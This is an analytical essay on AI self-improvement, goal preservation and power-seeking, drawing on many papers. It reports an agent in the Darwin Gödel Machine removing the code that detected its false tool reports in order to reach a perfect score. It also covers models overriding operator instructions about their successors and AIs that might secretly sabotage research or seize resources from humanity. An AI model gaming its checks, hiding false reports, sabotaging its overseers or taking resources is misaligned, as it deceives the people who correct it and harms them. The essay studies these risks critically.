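In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replace Schmidhuber's proofs with tests. Their machine makes a change to itself and then measures the result. They argue that nobody can prove in practice whether most changes to an AI system will help. For example, a tool for running tests that was designed for one set-up can confuse a code-writing program in another, even though such a tool might seem certain to help.

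The machine is a coding agent that consists of a language model and the Python code that gives it tools and instructions. The model, a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiment, stays fixed, and the agent rewrites only the code around it. In each round, a control program picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code. The new version then tries 10 programming problems. If it can still edit code, it tries 50 more, and the most promising versions try 200 in total. The archive keeps every version that runs and can still edit code, even those that score worse than their parents.

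After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50.0 per cent of the problems drawn from SWE-bench Verified, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, compared with 20.0 per cent for the original. A separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. A human programmer might have made the same sort of changes. The agent learned to view and edit parts of a file instead of the whole, and to make several attempts at a problem and pick the best.

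Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the improved versions were better at making improvements. When the original agent wrote every change, the system's progress soon tapered off. In another test they removed the archive, so that each change built on the latest working version, and a single bad change then held back later ones. The archive helped in the main run, where the best agent's ancestors included two versions that scored lower than their parents. A rule that accepted only immediate gains would have discarded both. The Gödel machine avoids this problem by reasoning about later rewrites, while the Darwin Gödel Machine has to try them.

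Most of the gains seem to be real improvements in coding rather than tricks that work on one test. When Zhang and colleagues swapped in a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original code scored 19.0 per cent on SWE-bench and the evolved code 59.5 per cent. The version evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the original's score. The version evolved on Polyglot improved less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5 per cent against the original's 20.0. These results show that a system can find useful changes to its own code without proving anything about them, although one SWE-bench run took about two weeks. They don't show that the system wants to improve, since the control program orders every change.

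A further experiment showed that a change can raise an agent's test score without improving the agent. Language models sometimes write text that looks like the output of a tool they never ran, such as a report that all tests have passed. Zhang and colleagues asked the machine to change its agent so that this stopped. To score each version, they had the software insert markers whenever the agent used a tool, then checked whether the model was producing the markers in its own text. One version scored 1.67 out of 2 without cheating. Another got a perfect 2 after only two changes by removing the code that inserted the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The false reports continued, but the check could no longer detect them. This happened even though Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agent, and they found that such cheating was more common when the code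 was not hidden.

Requiring a proof would not have prevented this. If a Gödel machine's utility function rewarded a clean result from the same check, the machine could prove that removing the markers was an improvement. A proof guarantees that a change serves the utility function as written, but someone still has to write a function that captures what they want. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows that even if a self-improving system never alters its goals, its true score can fall because the proxy measure differs from its real objective.

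Later systems change what the tests measure or how much of themselves they can edit. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges a version by how productive its whole line of descendants is. This comes nearer to Schmidhuber's idea of valuing a rewrite by what it leads to. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents improve by sharing experience. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the Hyperagents system can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, and has made gains in more than one domain.

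In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent could not edit the code that chose parents and managed the archive. Zhang and colleagues would like future versions to edit this code too, but they suggest keeping one part of the system unmodifiable so that it can evaluate the rest and halt it if necessary. An agent got around the existing test for false reports without ever seeing the scoring code, so the unmodifiable part would need a better test.

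## Why an agent might decline to improve itself

An agent that tests its changes instead of proving them safe risks altering its goal each time. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argues that most AIs able to improve themselves would have strong reasons not to. He starts from the usual argument that advanced AI endangers people: capable systems can have almost any goal, some dangerous means are useful for many different goals, and nobody knows how to reliably give a system the goals its maker intended. These premises don't depend on the maker being human, so if they hold, an AI that builds something more capable than itself runs the same risk its own makers did.

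An agent has a reason to become more capable and a reason to keep its goal, two of the instrumental aims that writers on AI name most often. If becoming more capable would endanger its goal, the agent has to choose between the two.

### A successor with goals of its own

Salib's simplest case is an AI that wants paper clips and builds a more powerful AI to collect steel. The steel AI begins taking apart the hardware its maker runs on. When the maker tries to disable it, the steel AI protects itself and destroys the maker.

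An AI may come into conflict with its successor even if it gives the successor the same goal by copying its own objective function, the code that scored it in training. If the function counts only the paper clips that the AI itself makes, the copy will count only its own, and the AI will have created a stronger competitor for the same metal. Two AIs that wanted paper clips to exist, whoever made them, would not have this conflict. Salib expects AIs to have the self-centred goal by default, because rewarding a system whenever anyone in the world makes a paper clip would teach it almost nothing. This is a good reason to reward a system only for its own clips, but the system might still learn the wider goal. If it never encounters anyone else's clips in training, both goals would earn the same score.

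An agent has less reason to fear its successor as a rival if it sees that successor as a continuation of itself. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes models trained to identify with, for example, their weights, their model family or their goal. When these models could influence a successor capable of carrying on what they identified with, they made it their own continuation about half the time, against the operator's instruction. Models without this training left the successor to the operator in 96 per cent of cases.

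The AI could also edit its own code or retrain itself, so that only one agent exists at any time and the same objective function still scores it. Salib thinks its goal could be lost even then, because an AI's goal may differ from its objective function. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when a system learns to pursue something that merely coincided with reward in training. In an experiment Salib cites, an AI earned reward for opening chests and needed a key for each one. Its training environment always had more chests than keys, so collecting every key made sense. In a new environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

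In the same way, the paper clip AI may have learned to value bending metal into clip shapes. If it retrains itself and finds that casting clips is more efficient, the new version may come to value casting. The objective function would score this as an improvement, but it would be a disaster by the original AI's standards. The original AI couldn't simply copy its liking for bending into the new version, because training spreads such goals over billions of parameters in a way nobody can yet read. People face the same obstacle when they try to align AI, so Salib concludes that AIs would find the problem about as hard as people do.

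### How likely the goal must be to survive

Even if Salib is right about the risk, an agent may do better to take it. Suppose its expected success is 1 if it stays as it is. An improvement would multiply that by k if its goal survives, which has probability p, and reduce it to 0 otherwise. An agent that maximises expected utility should then improve itself when pk is greater than 1. If the improvement would triple its success, p only has to exceed 1/3. The agent would accept a 60 per cent chance of losing its goal, for example, because 0.4 × 3 is 1.2.

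A failed successor may do worse than contribute nothing. Say the agent already has a stock of paper clips worth twice what it expects to make in future, and a hostile successor would melt them down. The failure then costs 2. Let h be this cost and s what the agent can expect if it leaves itself alone. It should improve itself when

pk − (1 − p)h > s, which rearranges to p > (s + h)/(k + h).

With k = 3, h = 2 and s = 1, p must exceed 0.6, which is a much stronger reason for caution. But the threshold also depends on what happens to an agent that stays the same. If advancing rivals would reduce s to 0.2 and a failed successor would do no harm (h = 0), p need only exceed about 0.07. With s still at 0.2 but h at 2, the threshold is 0.44.

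The agent's goal limits how large k can be. If an agent wants only to achieve something once and already has an 80 per cent chance of doing so, it can at best raise that chance to 100 per cent. Its k is therefore at most 1.25, and it should improve itself only if its goal is more than 80 per cent likely to survive the change. An agent with only a 10 per cent chance of success could gain a factor of 10, so it might accept a 10 per cent chance that its goal survives. Salib's argument therefore applies much more strongly to an agent with a modest goal almost within reach than to one with an unlimited goal or poor prospects.

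The risk of losing the goal grows with repeated self-improvement. If each improvement triples the agent's success and the goal has an even chance of surviving it, each one raises expected success by 50 per cent, so the agent should keep going. After five rounds, its expected success is about 7.6 times the starting level, but there is only a 3 per cent chance that it still has its goal.

Testing a successor before releasing it can also change the decision. With k = 3 and p = 0.3, an agent that gets nothing from a failed successor should not improve itself, because its expected success would be 0.9, compared with 1 if it stays as it is. But suppose a free test passes every successor that keeps the goal and catches three-quarters of those that don't. If the agent discards any successor the test catches, its expected success rises to about 1.43, so it should build the successor and test it. A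 successor that recognises the test might behave well until its release, a problem that people who test AIs also face.

### Gans's economy without property rights

The economist Joshua Gans reached a similar conclusion before Salib, using a formal model in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018). The model is a "jungle economy", in which stronger agents can take everything from weaker ones. People range in strength from 0 to 1. A paper clip AI starts with no strength but can spend resources to become stronger.

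Suppose people hold 100 units of resources, spread evenly over the range of strength, and overpowering the weakest fraction y of them uses up 40y² units. If the AI overpowers half of them, it has 50 − 10 = 40 units left for paper clips. If it overpowers everyone, it has 100 − 40 = 60 left, so it takes everything. Gans shows that the AI will do this whenever each increase in strength brings in more resources than it uses up.

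He then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in gaining power. Such a specialist would be stronger than the paper clip AI and would take its resources along with everyone else's. The paper clip AI would then make nothing, so it never switches the specialist on. It will switch on AIs that research better ways to make clips, because they have no power to seize resources and it can withhold resources from them. The paper clip AI then gets its resources by voluntary trade, and Gans concludes that its existence can't make people worse off.

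In the formula above, Gans sets p to zero for any improvement in power, so no gain is large enough to justify one. Salib identifies two contestable assumptions behind this result, both of which Gans discusses: that an AI could improve itself only by building narrower specialists, and that it could not align them. The paperclip AI might give the specialist the goal of handing over whatever it seized. Gans replies that the specialist could never be sure its maker needed nothing more from it, so it would keep gathering power just in case. Bostrom's agent keeps recounting its paperclips for a similar reason, and either would stop if it were content with near-certainty.

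The assumption about specialists matters more. Gans accepts that an AI could take everything if it could learn to gain power itself and commit its later self to its original goal. He says his paper can't settle whether this is possible. Salib's argument is broader because it also covers an AI that edits itself, but he has to argue that the goal is unlikely to survive, which Gans could assume.

### Which ability arrives first

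An AI will decline to improve itself only if it understands the danger. Salib considers three abilities an AI might gain: improving itself, recognizing the risk in doing so, and aligning the improved AI with its own goals. Whether the AI improves itself depends on the order in which it gains them.

| Order in which the abilities arrive | What the AI does | Salib's danger rating |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, see the risk, align | Improves itself, then pauses until it can align | Moderate |
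| Improve, align, see the risk | Improves itself without pausing | High |
| See the risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align | Low |
| See the risk, align, improve | Waits until it can improve itself | Low |
| Align, see the risk, improve | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, see the risk | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |

These ratings are not entirely consistent. An AI that learns to align its successors before it can improve itself will start improving itself as soon as it can, no matter when it first saw the risk. Yet Salib rates the danger low if the AI saw the risk before it learned to align its successors, and high if it saw the risk afterwards.

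He thinks an AI will most likely become able to see the risk of self-improvement first, then to improve itself, and then to align the improved system. An AI that can't grasp that a more capable system might have different goals doesn't know enough to improve itself deliberately, which also takes advanced skill in machine learning. Alignment should come last because there are many more ways to build a capable AI than a capable and aligned one. Human abilities follow the same pattern. Most people can understand the argument that AI is dangerous, very few can advance the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment.

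Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time once AIs reach roughly human level, at least if the AIs can influence it. They would be clever enough to see the risk but not to remove it. This would give people a chance to solve alignment first. If the AIs solved it first, they would align their successors with themselves, which would not protect people.

Salib would still be fairly optimistic if AIs learned alignment before self-improvement. People can already improve AI, so if alignment were the easier problem, they should solve it soon. This assumes that if alignment is easier than improvement for AIs, it is also easier for people. But an AI that wants only to bend metal may be able to pass on its goal much more easily than people can specify theirs.

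The predicted order also leaves out improvement by trial and error. The Darwin Gödel Machine found useful changes without needing to understand what a successor might want. Salib reasonably excludes such tools, because his argument, like the one he is answering, is about agents that improve themselves as a means to their goals. But AI could keep improving even if he is right about those agents.

AIs that would each prefer not to improve themselves might do so anyway for fear that others will. Salib thinks they could avoid such a race more easily than people can, because they might be able to show each other their code, an AI could predict what an exact copy of itself would do, and at first only a few AIs might need to agree. They might also stop people from building better AI by corrupting research data, adding bugs or damaging hardware, especially since people tend to stop running obsolete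 models. Salib suggests this sabotage could save people from building a superintelligence that destroys them. But an AI that secretly sabotages its makers' research has already made an important decision for them, so an AI's refusal to improve itself would not show that it was safe.

### When a goal stops making sense

Salib's agent risks having its goal replaced. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the physicist Max Tegmark describes a different risk, that a goal loses its meaning as the agent learns more. He imagines an AI whose goal is to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It encourages compassion and church attendance until it reaches a complete scientific understanding of people and discovers that there are no souls. Tegmark worries that other goals, such as making human life as meaningful as possible, could also turn out to be undefined. He is confident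 only that physical goals, such as a particular arrangement of particles, would stay well defined, and he knows of none that would guarantee human survival.

Tegmark also expects that an AI that understood how it worked might subvert the goal people gave it, just as people use contraception even though evolution shaped them to reproduce. The contraception example is closer to goal misgeneralization than to a change of goal because, as Tegmark says, people feel loyal to their own preferences, which never included spreading their genes.

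*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) replies that if an AI reflected on its goal and stopped making paperclips because it decided that preserving ecosystems was worthier, its goal had never been simply to make paperclips, but something like making paperclips until it found a worthier aim. An AI that valued only paperclips would change its goal in special cases, for instance if a stronger AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it did.

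This reply works when the old goal still makes sense, but the soul-saving AI's goal stops making sense if it discovers that souls don't exist. Even so, the AI has little reason to avoid finding out. If there are no souls, it can't save any whether or not it knows this, and if there are, better knowledge should help it save more. The discovery would be a bigger problem for the people who built it, because the AI's goal would no longer tell it what to do. Tegmark's worry is therefore a good reason to doubt that goals will survive self-improvement, but a weaker reason to expect an agent to refuse to improve itself.

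### Improvements that leave the goal alone

Salib's argument is stronger for some kinds of improvement than for others. Moving a chess robot's program to a faster processor doesn't change the robot's goal, and Salib accepts that better hardware is a relatively low-risk improvement. But he argues that to get it, an AI might need to do something as conspicuous as building a chip factory, which people could notice and stop. An AI that could rent computing time wouldn't need the factory. Salib also suggests that great speed could itself produce new goals, since a human mind running thousands of times faster would find ordinary life unbearably slow and would solve problems differently. But new circumstances mostly call for new means, which an agent can adopt without changing its final goal.

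An agent could also copy itself. Exact copies would have the same goals, but Salib points out that large groups often act in ways their members never intended, and that copies with self-centred goals would compete. The agent could reduce both risks by running a few copies briefly and deleting them when they finish. Another option is to give itself better tools, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did without changing its language model.

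A simple goal may be easy to preserve even through a deep improvement. If an agent's goal is a line of code that counts paper clips anywhere in the world, the agent can copy the line and check the copy. Salib's difficulty arises for goals that training has spread through a network, and today's most capable systems are trained networks. An agent with such a goal might still try to write it down, as Omohundro expects, but it would first have to know what the goal is.

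People may also order the improvement, whatever the AI would prefer, and companies racing each other have strong reasons to do so. Salib says that people could waste the pause he predicts by pushing AI past human level themselves. His argument is about what an AI would choose, so continued progress under human direction would not refute it, but would make it much less reassuring.

### What happens to goals in practice

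Researchers have begun to measure whether AI systems keep their original aims as they improve. Their results are relevant to p, but most of these researchers measure behaviour, such as whether a system refuses harmful requests, because they can't observe its goals directly.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied models that train on tasks they set themselves. They tested safety every 10 steps over 200 steps of training and found that it declined steadily. In another experiment, they kept the model's parameters fixed. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B summarised what it had learned from software problems over three rounds, then worked with those notes in view. Its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. The agent may not have acquired a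 new goal, since notes full of coding strategies could make it treat the next request as another coding task. But the result counts against the idea that an improvement is safe as long as it leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared personal assistants that could rewrite their own instructions, memory procedures or tools with otherwise identical ones that could not. The assistants that changed themselves completed more tasks in all but one comparison. They also made safety errors that the unchanged assistants avoided, such as disclosing access information that a task didn't require. Das and colleagues searched for tasks that would produce this contrast, so their results show that ordinary feedback can lead an agent to make harmful changes to itself, but not how often it does.

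Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, report more encouraging figures, though these are weak evidence that their model's goals survived self-improvement. They put the small model Qwen3-8B through up to 20 cycles of improvement on each of 189 tasks and calculated a "Goal Drift Index" from changes in the meaning, wording, structure and statistical make-up of its output. The index averaged 0.335, below their danger threshold of 0.44, partly because they stopped work on a task if the index crossed the threshold. Because the index compares outputs, correcting a wrong answer can raise it even when the goal hasn't changed. The paper also gives two different figures for the share of tasks that settled within the limit, 27.5 per cent in one place and 91.5 per cent in another.

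In two other experiments, researchers stated the agents' goals or values in words. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), some coding agents could edit their own value statements in every round. The statements grew longer and more specific to the task. Agents that started with different values ended with more similar scores than agents with fixed values, for which the gap between the highest and lowest average scores was three times as wide. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) studied agents that spent 15 steps maximising profit and then received the opposite goal of minimising emissions. How well they switched varied greatly between model families. These agents had not improved themselves, but an agent's record of past work can evidently affect which goal it pursues.

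All these experiments are short. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats it as an open question whether goals persist when language models revise their own improvement methods over longer sequences.

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation. Each model started from an empty prompt, tested its drafts in conversations and decided when to stop. Across 54 runs, the prompts kept returning to honesty, clarity and curiosity, even in the longest run, which Stroganov extended to 101 rounds with GPT-4o. He notes that this measures the content of the prompts, not the models' behavior. GPT-4o justified one new version by calling it a remarkable evolution, although it had mostly replaced adjectives and section labels.

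Some of these models did decline to keep improving themselves. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped voluntarily in all nine of their runs, while GPT-4o did so in only one of nine. Opus rejected 71.6 per cent of its own drafts and GPT-4o rejected 3.6 per cent. The Claude models typically explained that they had tested the current prompt and found no evidence that another change would help. They were judging that k was close to 1, whereas Salib's agent stops because p is too low.

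## A model of when taking more resources serves a goal

An agent can seize a field of solar panels without rewriting itself, so Salib's reason for declining self-improvement gives people little protection from an agent that wants more energy. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) use a mathematical model to determine when taking resources helps an agent reach its goal. They wanted to test a reassuring idea, which they attribute to the physicist Frank Tipler, that a powerful AI would leave people alone because resources are so abundant.

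### Regions and cheap lunches

The model divides the universe into n regions. At each time step, the agent chooses an action for every region. It has a pool of resources to divide among the regions, and the resources it commits to a region determine which actions it can take there. An action may use up resources, produce new ones, or both. Anything that widens the agent's choice of actions counts as a resource, including technology such as a furnace that turns ore into steel.

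The agent scores the final state of the universe by adding up a separate score for each region:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent then follows the feasible plan with the highest total. It is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ is the same whatever state the region is in. Anything the agent does there is purely instrumental, because the region can affect the total only by supplying resources for use elsewhere.

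Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for one region a "cheap lunch" if it returns everything the agent puts in and at some point produces something extra. Their example is building solar panels, which takes energy at first and pays it back later. (The formal definition is stricter, since every single step has to return what went into it.) Now let u be the best total the agent can reach in the other regions without any resources from region i, and let U* be a total it can reach there with the help of a cheap lunch in region i. Their main theorem is:

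if Uᵢ is constant and U* > u, every optimal plan extracts resources from region i

In the proof, a plan that extracts nothing from region i scores at most u elsewhere. Region i adds the same constant to the total either way, so the plan with the cheap lunch scores higher. An agent that is indifferent to a region will therefore still extract its resources if it can do so at a net gain and use them elsewhere. A further theorem covers an agent that cares about the region a little. If Δ is the largest difference the region's state can make to the agent's score, the agent will still extract resources whenever U* > u + Δ.

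Suppose an agent values only region A, where each unit of resources adds 1 to its score. Region B holds 10 units, and taking them uses up 3, so the agent takes them and gains 7. If B's inhabitants build defences so that taking the units would use up 12, the agent would lose 2, so it leaves B alone, though it still places no value on B. If the agent did value something in B that a raid would destroy, it would still raid the undefended region if it valued that thing at 5, but not at 8.

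Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate their theorems with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region holds the same number of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and leaves a permanent X. It can spend a unit to flip a 0 to a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, and gives some regions more weight than others. Suppose its home region has four 0s, and people live in another four-bit region, to which it gives no weight. Using only its home region, the agent can burn two bits and flip the other two, for a score of 2. If it burns the people's four bits instead, it can flip all four at home and score 4.

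An agent that gives the human region some weight will still interfere with it. If people like their bits in the pattern 0101, the agent will burn or flip nearly every 0, because it values the 1s and not the pattern.

### When trade beats seizure

The agent could also buy what it wants. If B's inhabitants will sell all 10 units for 5, the agent gains 5 by buying them.

| Cost of seizing the 10 units | Gain from seizing | Gain from buying | Best choice |
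|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 5 | Seize |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | Buy |
| 12 | −2 | 5 | Buy |

When both methods bring in the same goods, the agent buys if the price is lower than the cost of seizure. But people won't usually sell the land and food they live on, so seizure may bring in more. If the inhabitants will part with only 6 units, for a price of 3, the agent gains 3 from trade and prefers it only when seizure costs more than 7. In general, if trade brings in t units at price p and seizure brings in g units at cost c, trade is the better choice when

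t − p > g − c

provided that t is greater than p. Strictly speaking, the theorems don't predict theft at all, since a profitable purchase is also an action that extracts resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that an agent will trade when trade is the easiest way to get what it wants. They think this is a reasonable thing to expect only of a machine that is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

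### What the model assumes

Benson-Tilsen and Soares reason that extra resources never hurt an agent, because they only add to what it can do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the condition for this, which is that the old options stay available, keep their value and require nothing extra, while everything else stays the same, so the agent can always fall back on its old choice. Real acquisition, however, takes time, changes the agent's surroundings and may provoke a response. The regional model leaves out much of the time that acquisition takes, because the agent acts everywhere at once and cares only about the final state. Raiding region B never interrupts its work in region A, so the agent has no break-even horizon to consider.

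Resources also come in different kinds. In the model, one pool is clearly better than another only if it contains everything in the other and more. If an agent gains copper but loses its neighbours' goodwill, whether it is better off depends on its goal. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) raises a similar problem for power in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but thinks the claim may predict little because an agent's options can't always be ranked by power.

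The theorems apply only where extraction yields at least as many resources as it uses. In practice, the first units may take far fewer resources to extract than the last. Suppose extracting the first unit in region B uses 0.2 units of resources, and each further unit uses 0.2 more than the one before. Taking all 10 would use 11, so conquering the region would be a net loss. But the first four use only 2 in total, so the agent gains 2 by taking those and stopping. Defences that make conquest a net loss may still leave the most exposed resources open to theft.

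Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that stripping Earth would take more resources than it was worth, even for an agent that could gather far more in space. Each square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds about 100 million joules in living matter, and people already extract a surplus from it. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, a later essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Soares worked, describes an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would reduce the energy it collects by about 4.5 parts in 10 billion. The essay argues that the AI wouldn't leave the gap just because the loss was small, as a man with $170 billion wouldn't give someone $77 just because he could afford to.

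That is a good answer to anyone who expects an indifferent AI to be generous. But the same figure shows how little concern for Earth would be enough to change the AI's choice. If its score grew in proportion to its energy, and losing Earth would lower that score by one part in a billion, it would do better to leave the gap. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that nothing in the region matters to the agent, although the 0101 example shows that the agent also has to care about the right thing.

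The model also doesn't really represent other agents. Each region changes according to a fixed rule that depends on what the agent does there. The rule can include defences, but region B's inhabitants can't make an offer, strike first or get help from region C. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model can handle other agents only if the main agent already has a way to predict the results of its actions.

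### Rivals, bargains and credit

The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, lets people respond. He assumes an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which people own. If people can punish theft, and punishing it costs them less than putting up with it, the AI trades. If the AI is too strong to punish, it will take zinc without paying, but it still has to decide how much to take. Taking everything leaves people with less ability or reason to produce more. Let S be what the AI gets in the first period by taking everything, s what it gets in each later period after doing so, and T what it gets in every period by taking only part. With a discount factor of δ, it takes only part when

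δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

With S = 10, s = 2 and T = 4, δ must be at least 0.75. The same condition applies whether production falls because people flee to a rival AI or because they have nowhere to go and lose the incentive to work. Heavy discounting gives the AI more reason to plunder, whereas it gave the chess robot less reason to invest in a processor. Thompson therefore warns that making AIs short-sighted for safety could backfire.

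He also considers an AI that has only one chance to take anything. People could produce just enough to live on until the AI pays them in advance for more. A patient enough AI would pay, because it can't steal zinc that nobody has produced yet.

All of this depends on the AI wanting something that people produce. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, asks what happens as that need disappears. Let x be the share of all resources that people need to be as well off as they were before AI, θ the fraction of its full productivity that the AI would keep without human help, and γ the output it would lose in a conflict, as a fraction of its maximum. An AI that doesn't care about people will accept a deal that leaves them better off than before only if

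x < (1 − θ) + γ

Suppose people need a fifth of the resources and have no way to hurt the AI. If it would keep 70 per cent of its productivity without them, such a deal is possible, because the 20 per cent they need is less than the 30 per cent it would lose. If it would keep 95 per cent, a deal would require people to be able to reduce its output by more than 15 per cent of the maximum. Mohseni argues that even if people always have a comparative advantage in something, this only makes θ less than 1, whereas what they add has to be worth more than the share they need. He assumes, but does not prove, that more capable AI will need people less and have less to fear from them.

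Two sides may fail to reach a deal even when both would prefer one to a fight. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein 2025) applies a standard bargaining model of war to this problem and argues that two causes of failure are especially likely between AIs and people: poor information and the difficulty of making credible promises. An AI with poor information may think seizing region B would cost 3 when it would really cost 12, and so attack and lose. Promises become hard to trust if B's inhabitants expect the cost of seizure to fall from 12 to 3 next year. They then have little reason to believe the AI will keep trading as promised, and may strike while they are still strong.

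In the simpler game from *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026), people choose whether to trust an AI or move against it first. They trust it if fighting would leave it worse off, and otherwise the only equilibrium is conflict. Expecting an attack could give the AI more reason to fight.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds the regional theorems plausible but unsurprising. He already expected an AI that cared nothing for people to treat people badly, just as he grinds coffee beans every morning with little care for their welfare. But the argument for existential risk has to cover a wide variety of agents, including some that do care about people. The theorem with Δ implies that even these agents may sometimes move resources away from people to where they think the resources will do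 more good, as governments do. Disempowering humanity would mean taking far more, and Thorstad finds no argument that agents are likely to do that.

Thorstad is right that the theorems don't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The best reply is that nothing in the Bit Universe makes the agent stop at a moderate amount. If each unit is worth the same to the agent and requires the same resources to take, its reason for taking the first is also a reason for taking the last. But the theorems also allow cases where each further unit requires more resources to take, and the agent may then stop early, as in the four-unit raid.

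He also suggests borrowing from philosophers who study how to divide resources between people, nations and generations. They have proposed many ways to block extreme trade-offs, such as bounded utility, risk aversion, priority for the worst off and rules against certain acts. In this model, bounding the agent's utility doesn't protect a region the agent is indifferent to, as long as more resources would still raise its utility slightly. Risk aversion makes no difference because the model has no chance events. Priority for the worst off or a rule against stripping inhabited regions could work, but either would mean that the agent was no longer indifferent to what happens there.

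Thorstad points out that the designers presumably choose the weights in the Bit Universe. They could give the human region a large weight, and the agent would then bring resources into it. But the people who like the pattern 0101 would not be much better off, because a larger weight gives the agent more reason to turn their 0s into 1s. Designers would also have to specify what people want. Today's trained networks also have no list of region weights that a designer could edit.

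He also proposes that the agent estimate the probability q that people would judge an act not to be catastrophic, then multiply the act's utility by q or q². Suppose a dangerous act is worth 100 with q = 0.5, and a harmless one is worth 40 with q = 1. The agent chooses the dangerous act if it multiplies by q, which gives 50 against 40, but the harmless one if it multiplies by q², which gives 25 against 40. If the dangerous act were worth 1,000, it would still score 250 with q², and the agent would choose it. Thorstad's alternative, ignoring any act whose q falls below a threshold, avoids this problem. It still depends on accurate estimates for the acts with the highest utility, and the Darwin Gödel Machine got a perfect score by disabling the check on its false reports. Benson-Tilsen and Soares would agree with Thorstad that design matters, since they recommend either limiting how hard an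 agent optimises or giving it better goals.

Thorstad also objects that the agent is clever enough to overpower humanity, yet has preferences as crude as counting 1s and shows no moral understanding, although existing language models can reproduce a wide range of human moral judgements. A more sophisticated agent might see why it shouldn't strip an inhabited region. But according to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, an agent could understand morality perfectly and give it no weight. This reply shows only that such an agent is possible, while Thorstad wants to know how likely people are to build one. The model can't be used to estimate that likelihood because it takes the utility function as given.

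## Power as the range of goals an agent can still reach

Bostrom's thesis covers a wide range of final goals, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares must choose one utility function before their model predicts anything. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) describe what an agent can do in its surroundings, vary the rewards instead of fixing one goal, and ask what the best policies have in common. The machine learning conference NeurIPS published the paper in 2021, and most later theorems about power-seeking build on it.

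Co-author Rohin Shah had used the example of a twitching robot to show that any behaviour maximises some utility function. The model excludes most goals of that sort by attaching rewards to states of the world instead of to behaviour. A robot can't be rewarded for twitching unless the state records that it twitched.

### A formula for power

Turner and colleagues treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. A person tied to a chair has little power in this sense because most goals are out of reach. To measure an agent's power in a given state, they imagine giving it many different reward functions and average how well it could do on each:

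POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in state s. V*(s) is the largest total reward the agent could collect from s onwards, with each later step discounted by the factor γ. A patient agent has a γ close to 1. E stands for the average over reward functions.

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and has no control over that reward. The fraction at the front turns a discounted total into an average reward per step. For example, if the agent is stuck in a state with a reward of 0.5 at every step, its total at γ = 0.9 is 5. Subtracting the first 0.5 leaves 4.5, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives 0.5 again. Without the fraction, the totals would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

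Suppose a robot stands in front of two doors. One leads to a cupboard that it can never leave. The other leads to a hall with three rooms, where the robot must choose one and stay in it for good. The rewards for the cupboard and the three rooms are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The cupboard's reward is 1/2 on average, so the robot's POWER there is 1/2. From the hall, the robot can choose the best of the three rooms. The highest of three such numbers is 3/4 on average, so its POWER in the hall is 3/4. With n rooms it would be n/(n + 1), or 0.99 for 99 rooms.

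The robot's choice of door depends on its actual rewards. If it is very patient, only where it ends up matters. The cupboard and the three rooms are equally likely to be the best place, so the hall is the right choice in 3/4 of cases. The hall's POWER is also 3/4, but only by coincidence. If the rewards ran from 0 to 10, the hall's POWER would be 7.5, but the robot should still choose the hall in 3/4 of cases.

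A less patient robot also cares about the reward for passing through the hall, which is no better on average than the cupboard's. It should choose the hall in a fraction 1/2 + γ/4 of cases, which is 72.5 per cent at γ = 0.9 and 62.5 per cent at γ = 0.5. A robot that cares only about the next step is equally likely to prefer either door.

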